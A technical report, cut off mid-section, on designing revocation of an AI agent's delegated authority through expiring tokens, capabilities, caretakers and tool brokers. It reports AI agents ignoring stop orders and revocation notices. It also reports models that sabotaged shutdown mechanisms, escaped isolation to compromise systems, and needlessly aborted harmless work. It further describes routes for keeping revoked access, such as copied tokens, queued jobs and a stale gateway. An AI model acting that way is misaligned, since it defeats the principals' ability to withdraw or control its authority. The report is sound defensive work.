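# Revoking an AI agent's delegated authority: capabilities, expiring credentials and tool brokers

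## Delegated authority and what revoking it means

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which publishes standards for online identity, distinguishes agents from simple chatbots by their ability to act on choices the model makes as it runs. Agents act through tools, such as one that queries a database or one that pays a bill. A tool is often a wrapper around an existing web interface, with a description of its purpose and inputs so that a model can select it and supply the inputs. When the model requests a payment, the surrounding program sends the request to a payment service, which either moves the money or declines the request.

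A payment service moves money at an agent's request because a person or organisation, the *principal*, has authorised the agent to ask. The agent's *delegated authority* is the set of effects it can bring about because the principal allowed them. An *effect* is a change outside the agent that matters to someone, such as a payment, an email or a new version of a website going live. The model's own notes about a payment are not an effect. *Revocation* means withdrawing authority before it would have ended by itself. This is difficult because copies of credentials and half-finished jobs may already have carried the authority to other systems by the time the principal withdraws it.

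The running example in this report is a company with an agent that pays supplier invoices of up to $2,000, one every 20 seconds. The company is the principal, and its finance manager can withdraw the agent's authority on its behalf. For each payment, the agent picks an invoice, a gateway checks the amount and the credential, and the payment service prepares the transfer, then records it as final and sends it to the bank. Until the service records the transfer as final, some system can still drop the payment. The *commit point* is the last moment at which a system can still withhold an effect, so a revocation that arrives later cannot stop that effect.

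### Credentials and tokens

A *credential* is data that a service accepts as evidence of who is calling or of what the caller may do. The crudest way to delegate authority to an agent is to give it the owner's password. Hardt (2012) explained in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* that an owner who has shared one password with several applications can revoke one application's access only by changing the password, which cuts off the others too. Sharing credentials this way has returned with agents. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo say people commonly give agents their personal and company credentials.

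OAuth, the standard that Hardt edited, replaces the shared password with a separate credential for each application. It has four roles. In the invoice agent's case, the company is the resource owner, the payment service is the resource server, the agent's program is the client, and an authorization server issues tokens to the client once the owner has approved. The client presents the payment service with an *access token*, a string that stands for a stated scope and duration of access. It sends a *refresh token* only to the authorization server, which can return a new access token when the old one expires. Anyone revoking the agent's access has to deal with both tokens, because the agent can use a valid refresh token to get another access token, and an existing access token may keep working until it expires even after the refresh token is invalidated.

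Hardt's text also permits two designs for the token. It can be an identifier that the service uses to look up a record, or it can contain the whole authorization in a form that the service can verify directly. A principal can change the record after the token is issued, but a self-contained token doesn't reflect later changes, so a service that reads only the token will accept it until it expires.

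In the draft NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) name OAuth as the primary method of authorising agents in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely adopted protocol for connecting models to tools. Under MCP's rules, a protected tool server acts as the OAuth resource server and the agent's side acts as the client. But the rules make authorisation optional, and they direct tools that communicate with the agent through a local program's input and output to take credentials from their environment instead. An agent can therefore hold a working key that no OAuth server issued or can withdraw.

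The access token in the invoice example is a *bearer token*, which works for whoever presents it. NIST points out that long-lived tokens of this kind carry no cryptographic proof that the presenter is the rightful holder, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. NIST adds in the post that organisations commonly deploy short-lived agents without realising that the credentials should be short-lived too, so the credentials keep working after the agents have ended.

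### Access-control lists and capabilities

Access-control lists and capabilities are two old ways of granting permissions, and revocation works differently in each. An *access-control list* is kept with a resource and lists who may act on it. A *capability* is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and gives whoever presents it the right to use that resource in stated ways.

In Unix, the family of operating systems that includes Linux, any program can name a file by its path, but the system checks the file's permissions before letting the program open it. Once the file is open, the program holds a file descriptor, a number pointing into a table that the operating system keeps out of the program's reach. The descriptor is enough for reading or writing from then on, even if the file's permissions later change.

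Suppose the payment service has a list of permissions, with a row that allows the invoice agent to pay up to $2,000. If the finance manager deletes that row, the agent's next request that the service checks against the list will fail. This simple method depends on the service attributing each request to the right party. If another program submits the agent's payment under its own name, the service checks the wrong row. South describes a related problem in which agents act indistinguishably from their users. The row then belongs to a person, and deleting it locks out both the person and the agent.

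A service can accept a capability without checking who is presenting it. The agent can pass the capability, or a weaker version of it, to a helper without anyone editing an access list. Because capabilities are so easy to pass on, they are hard to recall, and withdrawing one requires a component between the holder and the resource, as "Capabilities that can be withdrawn" explains. A self-contained OAuth token works much like a capability. An OAuth token that is only an identifier is closer to an access list, because the service looks up a record that the principal's side can change.

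### Six operations that resemble revocation

People use "stop the agent" for several operations, and each of them can succeed while payments continue.

An agent that is only asked to stop can decide whether to comply. Anduril's *CancelTask*, documentation from a US defence-technology company, describes a call that can work this way. If the task has not yet gone to an agent, the system cancels it immediately. Otherwise, the system forwards the request, and the agent is responsible for determining whether cancellation is possible. The agent may respond with a rejection code and a message giving the reason. That could be sensible for a machine that cannot safely stop halfway, but it leaves the decision to an agent that may be the problem. Even an agent that stops on request may still have a valid token that somebody else can use.

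Cancelling a task only asks the service doing the work to stop. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) permits a server to ignore a cancellation if it does not recognise the request, has already finished processing it or cannot cancel it. Network delay can also make the cancellation arrive after the work is complete. A server that complies should send no response, and a client should ignore any response that arrives late. Over a web connection, the client cancels by closing the stream that would have carried the response. A caller that cancels a payment can therefore receive no response whether the service dropped the payment or made it. Google Cloud's *Method* page for cancelling an agent's task says developers should expect no more task updates, if the agent supports that, and does not mention effects. "Queued and scheduled actions" covers the measured failures.

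Killing an agent's process ends computation in one place. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists other places authority may have gone by then, including remote tasks, credentials, triggers, queues and the internal state of outside providers. In the paper's counterexample, several controls fail together. An agent puts a message in a durable queue and makes a reservation with a provider. A controller then cancels the task and receives confirmation, revokes the token that started the work, and sees the local process exit. All three reports are true, but the queue still holds the message, and a remote worker can pick it up and turn the reservation into an effect. Conversely, a process can keep running after a revocation without causing harm through payments, because every payment it requests is refused.

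Deleting the agent's identity, which administrators call deprovisioning, removes its account from the systems where it is registered. South recommends this for a decommissioned or compromised agent because, even after its current credentials are revoked, a surviving account may obtain new ones. The proposed method is a delete operation in SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across many systems. South described the SCIM extension for agents as experimental in October 2025. Deletion stops an action only if it takes effect at the service that carries out the action, and Booth and colleagues note that SCIM itself provides neither authentication nor authorization. If the company deletes the invoice agent's account at 14:00 but the payment service checks only a token's signature and expiry time, the service will still accept an unexpired token from 13:57 at 14:05. A company can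 also revoke the agent's authority to pay but keep its identity because the agent has other work to do.

Rolling back an effect means reversing a payment that has already committed. The finance team may persuade the bank to return the money from 13:59:40, but the agent will still pay the next invoice on schedule if its authority hasn't changed. Revoking that authority can stop all later payments, but it doesn't recover money already paid.

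Revocation in law and revocation in software can each happen without the other. A letter from the finance manager may be enough to end the agent's mandate in law while the payment service goes on accepting its token. Conversely, disabling the agent's access may leave the company bound to outsiders. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that revocation ends an agent's actual authority but does not by itself end its ostensible authority, on which a third party may rely because the principal has held the agent out as authorised. The paper cites *Drew v Nunn*, an English case of 1879, in which a man's insanity had ended his agent's actual authority, but he remained bound to a trader who had no notice of the insanity. On this reasoning, the company could disable every payment token at 14:00 and still owe a supplier for an order that the agent emails at 14:05.

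It is uncertain how far courts would extend this to software. *Drew v Nunn* concerned a human agent, and Blycha and colleagues write that an AI agent is not an agent in law. They propose contracts under which a revocation sent through a shared technical system counts as notice to the other party. They say it depends on legislation whether a registry entry would count as notice to anyone outside such a contract.

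### The invoice agent at 14:00:00

The example starts with almost no protection: a spending limit, a token that expires, and gateways that check both. A gateway is one kind of *enforcement point*, meaning any component that can refuse a call. At 14:00:00 the finance manager withdraws the agent's authority to pay. Five things remain:

- (A) the agent's own access token, issued at 13:57 and valid for ten minutes;
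- (B) a copy of that token in the hands of a sub-agent, a second agent to which the first has passed some of its work;
- (C) a payment that passed its check at 13:59:59.9 and has not yet committed;
- (D) three payments in a queue for 14:30, which a queue worker (a program that takes jobs from the queue and runs them) will make under its own credential;
- (E) one of the company's two regional gateways, which news of the revocation has not reached.

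If nobody intervenes, token A stays valid until 14:07. At one payment every 20 seconds, the agent could make 21 more payments, worth up to $42,000. The copy at B expires at the same time, but the sub-agent holding it isn't limited to the agent's pace, so the two together could spend more than $42,000. The exposure at C is a single payment of at most $2,000, but this case is still awkward because the check gave the right answer when it ran.

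The queue at D holds less money, $6,000 at most, but stays dangerous for longer. Its payments are due 23 minutes after the agent's token expires, and they will run without anyone presenting that token. The gateway at E holds no authority of its own but still accepts the old authority. If the agent can choose its route, it can get around a refusal at the informed gateway by retrying once through E. The sections from "Credentials that expire" to "Combining the mechanisms" deal with these five items.

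### The aim

Revocation aims to ensure that, after a known time bound, no new effect commits on the withdrawn authority. If the principal revokes at time *t* and the bound is *W*, then every effect that commits later than *t* + *W* must rest on some other authority. The *residual window* is the time between the revocation and the last moment at which the old authority can still produce an effect, and *W* is an upper bound on its length.

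The finance manager should be able to state *W* before anything goes wrong. With a bound of one minute, an agent keeping to its usual pace could make three more payments, worth up to $6,000. But the bound would have to hold for all five items, and the queue at D alone currently extends the window to at least half an hour. Whether a payment breaks the bound depends on when it commits. If authority is revoked at 14:00, a payment that passes its check before then but commits at 14:10 breaks a one-minute bound. A payment that committed at 13:59:59 doesn't break it, even if the receipt arrives after the revocation.

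Zhu and Wang define a similar aim, which they call root-scoped authorization quiescence. They require each service that makes protected effects to install a *fence*, a rule that refuses the old authority from then on. They also require an exact account of what the service accepted on that authority before installing the fence. Their definition orders events at each service but sets no deadline, so a fence that is slow to be installed can satisfy it, whereas the aim here includes a deadline. Their definition is stricter about evidence. When they cannot establish whether a service has installed its fence, the result is "indeterminate", and a timeout does not count as success. If a finance manager cannot find out whether the gateway at E has received the revocation, the result is indeterminate at 14:01 and still indeterminate at 14:06.

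The aim does not cover past effects or information that the agent has already read. If the agent has seen suppliers' prices and bank details, revocation does not remove them from its context or from the sub-agent's. Sending those details to someone else would be a new effect, which the aim covers only if the sending depends on the authority the principal withdrew.

The aim also leaves alone any work that someone has authorised independently. The queue worker at D may be running jobs for other departments. Zhu and Wang warn that shutting down a shared worker like this would stop valid work, while letting it continue unchanged could allow it to present the withdrawn authority as its own. They allow shared work to continue only after it has been explicitly tied to current authority that is sufficient without the part the principal withdrew. If the head of purchasing had separately approved one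 of the three queued payments, and had the power to do so alone, that payment could still go out at 14:30 under that approval.

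## What the design must withstand

The invoice agent may request another payment at 14:00:20, twenty seconds after the finance manager withdrew its authority. This could happen because the agent has not heard of the withdrawal, has made a mistake, has been deceived, or is trying to keep its access. The company will rarely know the reason at the time, so the design has to stop the payment in every case.

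### Four kinds of agent

An uninformed agent never learns of the revocation. It read its approval at 13:57, has seen nothing to contradict it since, and moves on to the next invoice. Giving the agent a way to check may not be enough. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, gave agents coding tasks whose instructions named a command for checking whether an approval still stood. In 12 runs with three commercial models, the approval disappeared without notice, and no agent used the command before first trying to publish the code.

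A mistaken agent may misread the revocation as covering only one supplier, or put one supplier's account number into another supplier's payment. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes the second kind of error in its threat model, where a wrong value from trusted material reaches a tool call although nobody planted hostile text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) works from the assumption that language models are unreliable rather than malicious.

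In a *prompt injection*, an attacker puts text in something the agent reads, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction. For example, a supplier could add a line to an invoice claiming that the finance manager restored payments at 14:01. The threat model in *aiAuthZ* (2026) assumes that an attacker can place any text anywhere in the model's context, including in messages from other agents.

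The last kind of agent works to keep its access. It might renew its tokens early, pass copies to sub-agents or schedule payments before anyone objects. This behavior could come from the model's own training or from an outsider who has taken over the agent. *AID-Guard* (2026) assumes an adversary with full control of the agent and its sub-agents, who may also hold the ordinary credentials of another compromised user. There is also some evidence that models resist without an attacker. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) cites 2025 experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task, in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

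### Telling the agent

Sending the agent a notice takes almost no effort, so designers need to know how often notices work. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 synthetic tasks in which an agent reads records, prepares a change and writes it to a service. The system prompt permitted a change only while the approval and the conditions under which its owner gave it still held.

After the agent's first preparation or write returned, the experiment withdrew the approval or the permission to use the chosen route in 22 of 36 cases per condition. In the other 14, it changed something the approval depended on, such as the version of a record. The agent got either no signal, a factual notice with the result of its preparation step, or a status tool it could query throughout the task. The services in this part of the study did not check authority themselves, so any restraint came from the model.

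The table shows the number of runs in which the agent completed its task through an unauthorised effect. The last column covers only runs with the status tool.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Checked status after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
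| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some of the runs.

Without a signal, all five models mostly went ahead. The test setup made this unavoidable for the 22 withdrawals, because nothing the agent could read revealed them. The other 14 changes are more informative, since an agent could have found them by rereading the records. GPT still completed 8 of these 14 without authority, Sonnet 9, Qwen 11 and Gemma 13. Fable completed 6 of the 11 that its provider answered.

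The notice nearly eliminated unauthorised completions for GPT, Fable and Sonnet, but was less effective for Qwen and Gemma. Twelve of Qwen's 15 unauthorised completions occurred because the model submitted the write together with the preparation step, before any notice could arrive. Santos-Grueiro therefore also compared pairs of runs that were identical up to the change and in which the notice came before any write. In those pairs, the notice reduced unauthorised completions from 14 of 22 to 3 for Qwen and from 32 of 32 to 8 for Gemma.

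The status tool mainly helped the model that used it more often. GPT checked it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and its unauthorised completions fell from 25 to 2. Sonnet checked it in a third of its runs, and its unauthorised completions fell only from 30 to 22.

Models can also stop when they should proceed. In a separate experiment, Santos-Grueiro showed each model the result of a validity check and had it either commit or abort the action without checking again. Qwen committed 207 of 215 actions that carried an explicit warning, while GPT committed 4, and Gemma and Sonnet committed none. But GPT also aborted all 54 harmless controls, and Gemma and Sonnet committed fewer than half of theirs. A company that relied on any of these last three models to decide when to stop would have blocked a good deal of valid work.

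These counts do not predict how often a deployed agent will comply. Each synthetic task ran once per condition, and the study did not separate the effects of a model's size or family from those of its tool format and serving setup. The provider refused 107 of Fable's 288 runs in the service study under a policy on cyber misuse, so the answered runs are a selected subset. Sonnet's zero in 36 is compatible with a true rate of about 10%, even if the runs are treated as independent. The agents could also see the rule while doing ordinary work, and no attacker interfered.

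Munirathinam found weaker compliance with an order to stop. Agents checking the health of a server received the order after their first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not stop in any of 40 runs. Neither model mentioned the order when it appeared in a command's output. When it appeared in the conversation, they acknowledged it in all 20 runs but still finished the remaining checks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received the order in a command's output, stopped in 16 of 20 runs. These models are mostly older than Santos-Grueiro's, and the task was harmless and read-only, so the gap between the two studies can't be attributed to a single cause.

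The company should still send the notice. It prevents most unauthorised attempts by some models, and it lets an agent look for work it may still do. But the finance manager can't rely on the notice when stating *W*, the bound on how long the old authority stays usable. Compliance varies too much between models, and the notice may arrive late or get lost.

### Requests that something else decides

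The alternative is to treat everything the agent produces as an untrusted request. At 14:00:20 the payment service receives a request to pay a supplier $1,400 under token A. It decides from the request, the credential and the current record of authority. It ignores the agent's reasons and its belief that it has permission, so it refuses the request whichever of the four kinds of agent sent it. If the bound *W* holds for every possible sequence of requests, the company doesn't need to know which kind of agent it has.

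The agents do differ in what they request. An uninformed agent will probably keep to its usual gateway, but one that wants to keep its access may try the gateway at E, replay old messages and time requests to arrive before the revocation takes effect. It may also attack the components that refuse it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares this to an operating system kernel, which must safely handle any call from a hostile program. Its security argument does not depend on assumptions about the model's behaviour, and it applies whether a prohibited action comes from manipulation, error or misaligned objectives.

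In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) similarly require that an agent be unable to exceed the authority explicitly delegated to it, even when an attacker wholly controls its output. They built a runtime in which the model itself decided whether to allow an action, and all four attacks they tried succeeded. Both work for VotalAI, which sells software for controlling agents, but the result is unsurprising because an attacker who controls the model in such a runtime also controls the permission check.

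Where the check sits also matters. Munirathinam put one in the program that runs the model, so that a stop order in any tool result ended the agent's loop. The check worked in 120 of 120 runs across six models, compared with 28 of 120 when the agents could choose whether to stop. Munirathinam notes that the design guarantees this result, but that the check doesn't affect an agent running outside the loop. In the invoice example, the check could stop the main agent while the sub-agent at B kept using its copy of the token.

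Revocation does not prevent misuse that happens before it. At 13:58 a deceived agent could pay a fraudulent invoice for $1,900, and the gateway would approve the payment because the amount was within the limit. *aiAuthZ* acknowledges a related gap, in which individually permitted calls add up to an outcome nobody wanted.

### What must be trusted

Because the agent is not trusted, the remaining trusted components matter more. Later sections add a *tool broker*, a service outside the agent that holds the real credentials and decides whether to allow each tool call. The table applies the usual trust assumptions to the invoice example.

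| Component | What the company relies on | What follows if an attacker controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Credential issuer | It issues the agent no payment tokens after 14:00 | It can issue new tokens that the gateways accept, so withdrawing the old ones achieves little |
| Signing keys | They stay out of reach of agents and outsiders | A thief can forge tokens that appear in no issuer's records. Replacing the key also invalidates honest tokens |
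| Tool broker | It refuses calls that rest on withdrawn authority | It can pay with the credentials it holds until the company revokes those at the payment service |
| Payment service | It checks authority at the commit point | It can commit any payment and report a refusal. Outside records, such as the bank's, may be the only evidence |
| Clocks | They agree closely enough for an expiry time to mean the same everywhere | A clock that someone sets back keeps expired tokens usable |

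Clock errors can keep a credential usable past its intended lifetime. Let τ be that lifetime and ε the most by which either the issuer's or the service's clock differs from the true time. An issuer whose clock is ε fast sets the expiry ε too late, and a service whose clock is ε slow accepts the credential for a further ε. The last use can therefore come as late as τ + 2ε after issue, a limit that Santos-Grueiro proves for approvals passed between two services. If the company's clocks are accurate to one second, a ten-minute token could remain usable for up to two extra seconds. Santos-Grueiro estimated the offset between two cloud machines at under 0.85 milliseconds, so ordinary drift can be negligible. But a payment service whose clock ran two minutes slow would accept token A until 14:09, long enough for six more payments worth up to $12,000. For this reason *AID-Guard* requires a trusted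 source of time that can detect when someone has turned it back.

A company that ties each token to one program, so that a thief cannot use it elsewhere, must also trust the system that identifies programs. In Dantuluri and Sundi's test, a stolen token worked when the attacker could present the victim program's identity.

The written policy needs the same protection. *Bounded Agents* (2026) counts the signed policy and the approval service among its trusted components. *AgentCap* (2026) promises that an effect reaches a tool only if the configured policy allows it, but warns that its review tools cannot make up for a policy that allows too much. If someone leaves the invoice agent's permission in place under a second name, payments can continue even when every component in the table works as intended.

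All these designs need *complete mediation*, which means that every path to a protected effect passes through an enforcement point. If a developer left a payment key in the agent's environment, or the agent can log in to the bank's website through a browser, the agent can still pay even if the gateway refuses every request after 14:00. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats an agent's outputs as "requests to adjudicate" and states that the guarantees depend on every call reaching the monitor. To ensure this, a company has to search for other paths and close them.

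### Two adversaries compared

Zhu and Wang treat the agent as untrusted, as does Santos-Grueiro, but they defend against different failures. Zhu and Wang's adversary succeeds if a verifier certifies that the old authority has ended while someone can still use it or while an effect made under it remains unaccounted for. Santos-Grueiro's adversary succeeds if even one effect commits without a complete, current justification.

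Zhu and Wang give their adversary a network of agents and services. The adversary controls the agent's planning and any sub-agents that cooperate. It can build long delegation chains, keep renewable credentials, schedule delayed work and pass off dependent work as independently authorised. It can also replay and reorder messages and crash a coordinator at any instruction. Networks may stay split for an unlimited time. The adversary cannot forge signatures, rewrite the committed record of revocations or break the atomic installation of a fence. Nine of the paper's eleven assumptions support safety, and the other two concern only whether the shutdown eventually finishes.

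In Santos-Grueiro's threat model, the adversary controls web pages, tool results or messages between agents, and can use them to make the agent propose a different effect. The adversary can also delay an action after the agent has seen a valid approval. The model also covers accidents, such as a colleague revoking an approval during ordinary work. It makes the strong assumption that the services issuing approvals report facts honestly and never reuse an identifier. Zhu and Wang's formal model includes crash recovery, but Santos-Grueiro's does not.

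Neither paper claims protection if an attacker takes over the enforcement point or if an effect bypasses it. Zhu and Wang require a full list of the services and channels through which the old authority could act, and their theorem doesn't cover an effect path missing from that list. Santos-Grueiro requires a policy that declares every fact relevant to authorisation. His model fits the payment at C, which passed its check just before the revocation. The sub-agent, the queue and the uninformed gateway need Zhu and Wang's broader model. A design for all five items has to take the harsher assumption from each paper.

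Some published threat models assume too weak an adversary for this design. *Bounded Agents* assumes that the adversary cannot operate across session boundaries. The payments at D run at 14:30 under another program's credential, possibly long after the agent's session has closed. That assumption would therefore exclude one of the cases the company most needs to handle.

### Access that nobody lent

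Revocation ends authority that a principal lent, but not access that an agent gained by exploiting a flaw. If a bug in the payment service lets anyone submit a transfer without a token, the finance manager has no grant to withdraw, and deleting the agent's tokens will not stop it from submitting transfers. Someone has to repair the service or disconnect it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's models got around controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by evaluators at METR, describes a hack that agents coordinated over several days.

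Revocation can still help after an intrusion. If the intruder is using a credential that the company lent to another program, the company can withdraw that credential once it knows which one it is. Revocation is harder when the flaw is in a broker or another trusted component, because the intruder may be able to undo the revocation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* considers the objection that capable agents will always find such flaws. It attributes the July incident to failures to apply principles such as complete mediation across the whole system, and argues that the incident does not show containment to be inherently ineffective. It concedes that such containment is hard to build and validate, particularly when it depends on large, general-purpose services.

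## Capabilities that can be withdrawn

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that a capability can be taken back after it is handed over. Many security researchers have believed otherwise, and the paper calls their belief the Irrevocability Myth. It quotes Chander, Dean and Mitchell, who wrote in 2001 that when capabilities are unforgeable references, delegation is trivial and revocation infeasible. If revocation were infeasible, a company that gave its invoice agent a capability to pay could stop the agent only by disabling payments for everyone.

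### The objection and the reply

Miller and colleagues trace the belief to two facts:

- A capability is sufficient for access, whoever holds it.
- Only the holder can give a capability up. Even the creator of the resource cannot remove it from another program.

Access, once granted, therefore seems to last as long as the resource does. Copying capabilities makes the problem worse. Redell's *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems* (1974) considers a program that grants another program some rights to a resource and later sends a weaker capability to replace the original. The recipient may keep both, and may already have passed copies of the original to other programs, so the owner has to assume that nothing has changed.

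Redell examined several remedies. The system could halt all other activity and search every program's memory for copies, which he thought impractical. It could mark a capability as uncopyable, but then the holder could not pass it as an argument when calling another program. The owner could also change the resource's internal identifier, which would immediately make every existing capability for it useless. But at the payment service, this would lock out payroll along with the invoice agent.

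Miller and colleagues accept that nobody can remove the agent's capability, but argue that the agent never needed one for the payment service itself. The company can create a small program, a *forwarder*, that holds the capability for the payment service and passes requests to it. The agent gets a capability for the forwarder, and the company keeps a separate one that switches the forwarder off. When the finance manager uses the switch at 14:00, the agent still holds its capability for the forwarder, but its requests no longer reach the payment service. The sub-agent's requests stop getting through too, because the agent could pass on only its access to the forwarder.

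The reply works only where a program can stand in for the resource. Miller and colleagues grant that the objection holds for capabilities that behave like physical keys, which people can copy freely and which open one particular lock. A self-contained OAuth token is close to this case. If the payment service accepts the agent's token directly, the agent can bypass the forwarder. So the forwarder has to hold the real credential and keep it from the agent, as "Tool brokers" describes.

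### The caretaker

Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, give code for a forwarder of this kind, which they call a caretaker. A simplified version needs seven lines:

```
function make_caretaker(target):
    function caretaker(request):
        if target is empty: return "refused"
        return target.handle(request)
    function revoke():
        target = empty
    return caretaker, revoke
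```

The company calls `make_caretaker` with the payment service as `target`. It gives `caretaker` to the agent and keeps `revoke`. The two functions share the variable `target`, which the agent cannot access. Until the company calls `revoke`, the caretaker forwards every request to the payment service. Calling `revoke` empties the variable, so the caretaker can no longer forward requests. The caretaker's code does not depend on what the requests contain, so it would also work in front of a mailbox or a database.

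Programs can also stack caretakers. If the agent wraps its caretaker in a second one and gives that to the sub-agent, the agent can cut off the sub-agent alone, and the finance manager can still cut off both. Redell wanted programs to have this ability to withdraw access they had passed on, without gaining power over anyone else's access.

Miller and Shapiro credit the caretaker to Redell, but he treated it as a standard "escape hatch" with drawbacks. Every access requires an extra call, which could take longer than the memory access it protected. A caretaker that serves several callers with different rights also has to tell them apart and record what each may do, which duplicates the system's own access control. Redell avoided this by using a separate caretaker for each set of rights. The extra call adds little delay for an agent that makes one payment every 20 seconds, and separate caretakers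 let the company stop one agent without disturbing another.

Redell also described a form of indirection that needs no extra program. The owner keeps the capability in a slot in its own memory and gives the recipient a pointer to the slot. Whenever the recipient uses the pointer, the system follows it to whatever the slot contains. The owner revokes access by emptying the slot.

The recipient still has the pointer after revocation, so if the owner later puts a different capability in the same slot, the recipient can use that one too. To prevent this, either owners must never reuse a slot, or the system must put matching identifiers in the pointer and the slot and compare them on every access. Redell expected this comparison to be cumbersome. PORTICO, the agent system described below, relies on a similar one.

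### Membranes

A simple caretaker controls the agent's requests to a resource but not what the resource returns. Miller and Shapiro note that their caretaker is safe only if the resource never gives its clients direct access to itself.

Suppose that at 13:58 the agent asks, through the caretaker, to prepare a batch of payments. The payment service returns a capability that lets the agent add payments to the batch and submit it without going through the caretaker. After the finance manager calls `revoke` at 14:00, the caretaker refuses every request, but the agent can still add payments to the batch and submit it at 14:05.

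A *membrane* prevents this by putting a caretaker around every capability that comes back, with one switch that disables them all. In the code above, the fourth line would return a wrapped version of the reply, so the agent would receive a wrapped batch. If the agent then retrieved a payment from the batch, the membrane would wrap that too.

The membrane also has to wrap capabilities that the agent passes out through it. For example, the agent might give the payment service a capability for reporting that a transfer has finished. Without a wrapper, the service's reports could give the agent new capabilities that the switch does not control.

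A membrane can wrap only what it recognises as a capability. Miller and colleagues point out that nearly all capability systems keep capabilities separate from ordinary data, so a program cannot pass one on by writing out its bits. But agents' tools often return plain text, which may include a password or a download link that works for anyone. If the membrane lets text through unchanged, the agent will still have any such password or link after revocation.

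### What access lists do more easily

Access lists make it easier to find out who can reach a resource. Miller and Shapiro quote Karger and Herbert, who described a security officer investigating a compromised object and trying to learn who has access to it. With an access list, the officer can read the names kept with the object. With caretakers, an officer who searches for capabilities finds the caretaker but not the agent behind it, whose access depends on what the caretaker does. Miller and Shapiro acknowledge that when a program limits access in this way, as it should, the officer's query fails.

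They conclude that listing permissions was never an adequate analysis. Access lists are incomplete in a similar way, because a user who may read a file can send its contents to a user who may not. But an incomplete list of names is still more useful for starting an investigation than the name of a forwarder. A company that uses caretakers should record which ones it issued and to whom, although the record won't show where an agent has passed them.

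Access lists suit people better than short-lived programs. Miller and colleagues write that access lists appeal because administrators can list subjects they know, such as humans. In 2003, the researchers knew of no access-list system that treated each running program as a separate subject. A company whose agents start new sub-agents every few minutes would have to add and remove entries just as often, or let sub-agents share an entry and revoke their access all at once.

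People had already built capability systems with revocation when Gutmann (2015), in a mailing-list post about the paper *Capability Myths Demolished*, objected that anyone can "demolish" a myth with carefully picked examples and theoretical solutions that need not work in practice. The objection is therefore weak on revocation. Miller and colleagues report that the CAP-III system implemented Redell's method, and that KeyKOS and EROS cached the route through forwarders to save time. Cohen and Jefferson, in *Protection in the Hydra Operating System*, describe revocation mechanisms in the core of another capability system.

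### The confused deputy

Permissions attached to programs cause a different problem when one program acts for another. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) described an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its statistics and the company's billing file. A user named the billing file as the destination. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

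Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources and no way to specify which one it was using. Checking file names would not have solved the problem. Users had good reasons to write in other directories, the directory holding the sensitive file had not been named when the programmers wrote the output code, and new sensitive files could appear at any time. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its own authority and the user's, but some programs needed more than two sources of authority.

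In a capability system, the user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. The capability both identifies the file and grants the right to write to it, so a user who may not write to the billing file has no such capability to give. The compiler uses its own capability to write the statistics and the user's to write the debugging output. Miller and colleagues argue that the usual form of the attack, in which someone names a resource they may not use, cannot occur when the name and the right are inseparable. They add that no security model prevents people from writing bad programs, and a careless compiler could still use the wrong capability.

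A confused deputy can also undo a revocation. Suppose the company has a month-end program that pays overdue invoices under its own permission and accepts invoice numbers from other programs. At 14:05 the agent, which can no longer pay anything itself, sends the number of an overdue invoice, and the program pays it. If the program required the agent to supply a capability for the payment, the request would fail, because the agent has only its caretaker, which has stopped working. The queue worker at D has the same weakness as the month-end program, because it pays under its own credential.

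Hardy thought capabilities had to be the foundation of a system. He wrote that some systems that added them to older mechanisms suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained. Most companies that use agents have no such foundation, so they have to add capabilities in front of ordinary tools.

### PORTICO

Santos-Grueiro's *Lingering Authority* describes PORTICO, a system that sits between a coding agent's model and its tools. PORTICO gives the model temporary capabilities and withdraws each one when the reason for granting it no longer applies.

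Before the agent starts, someone writes a *task contract*. It lists what the agent may use from the beginning, what it may request later, which events end a grant, and what is always forbidden. The agent's access then goes through four steps:

1. **Request.** The agent asks for something outside its initial access.
2. **Grant.** If a rule in the contract covers the request, PORTICO issues handles that the agent can use from its next turn. The request itself does not read or change anything.
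3. **Invoke.** The agent calls a tool with a handle, and PORTICO checks the handle before letting the call through.
4. **Closure.** A trusted event ends the grant, for example when tests that PORTICO launched have passed or an authenticated person revokes it. The model's own claim to have finished can neither close a grant nor extend one.

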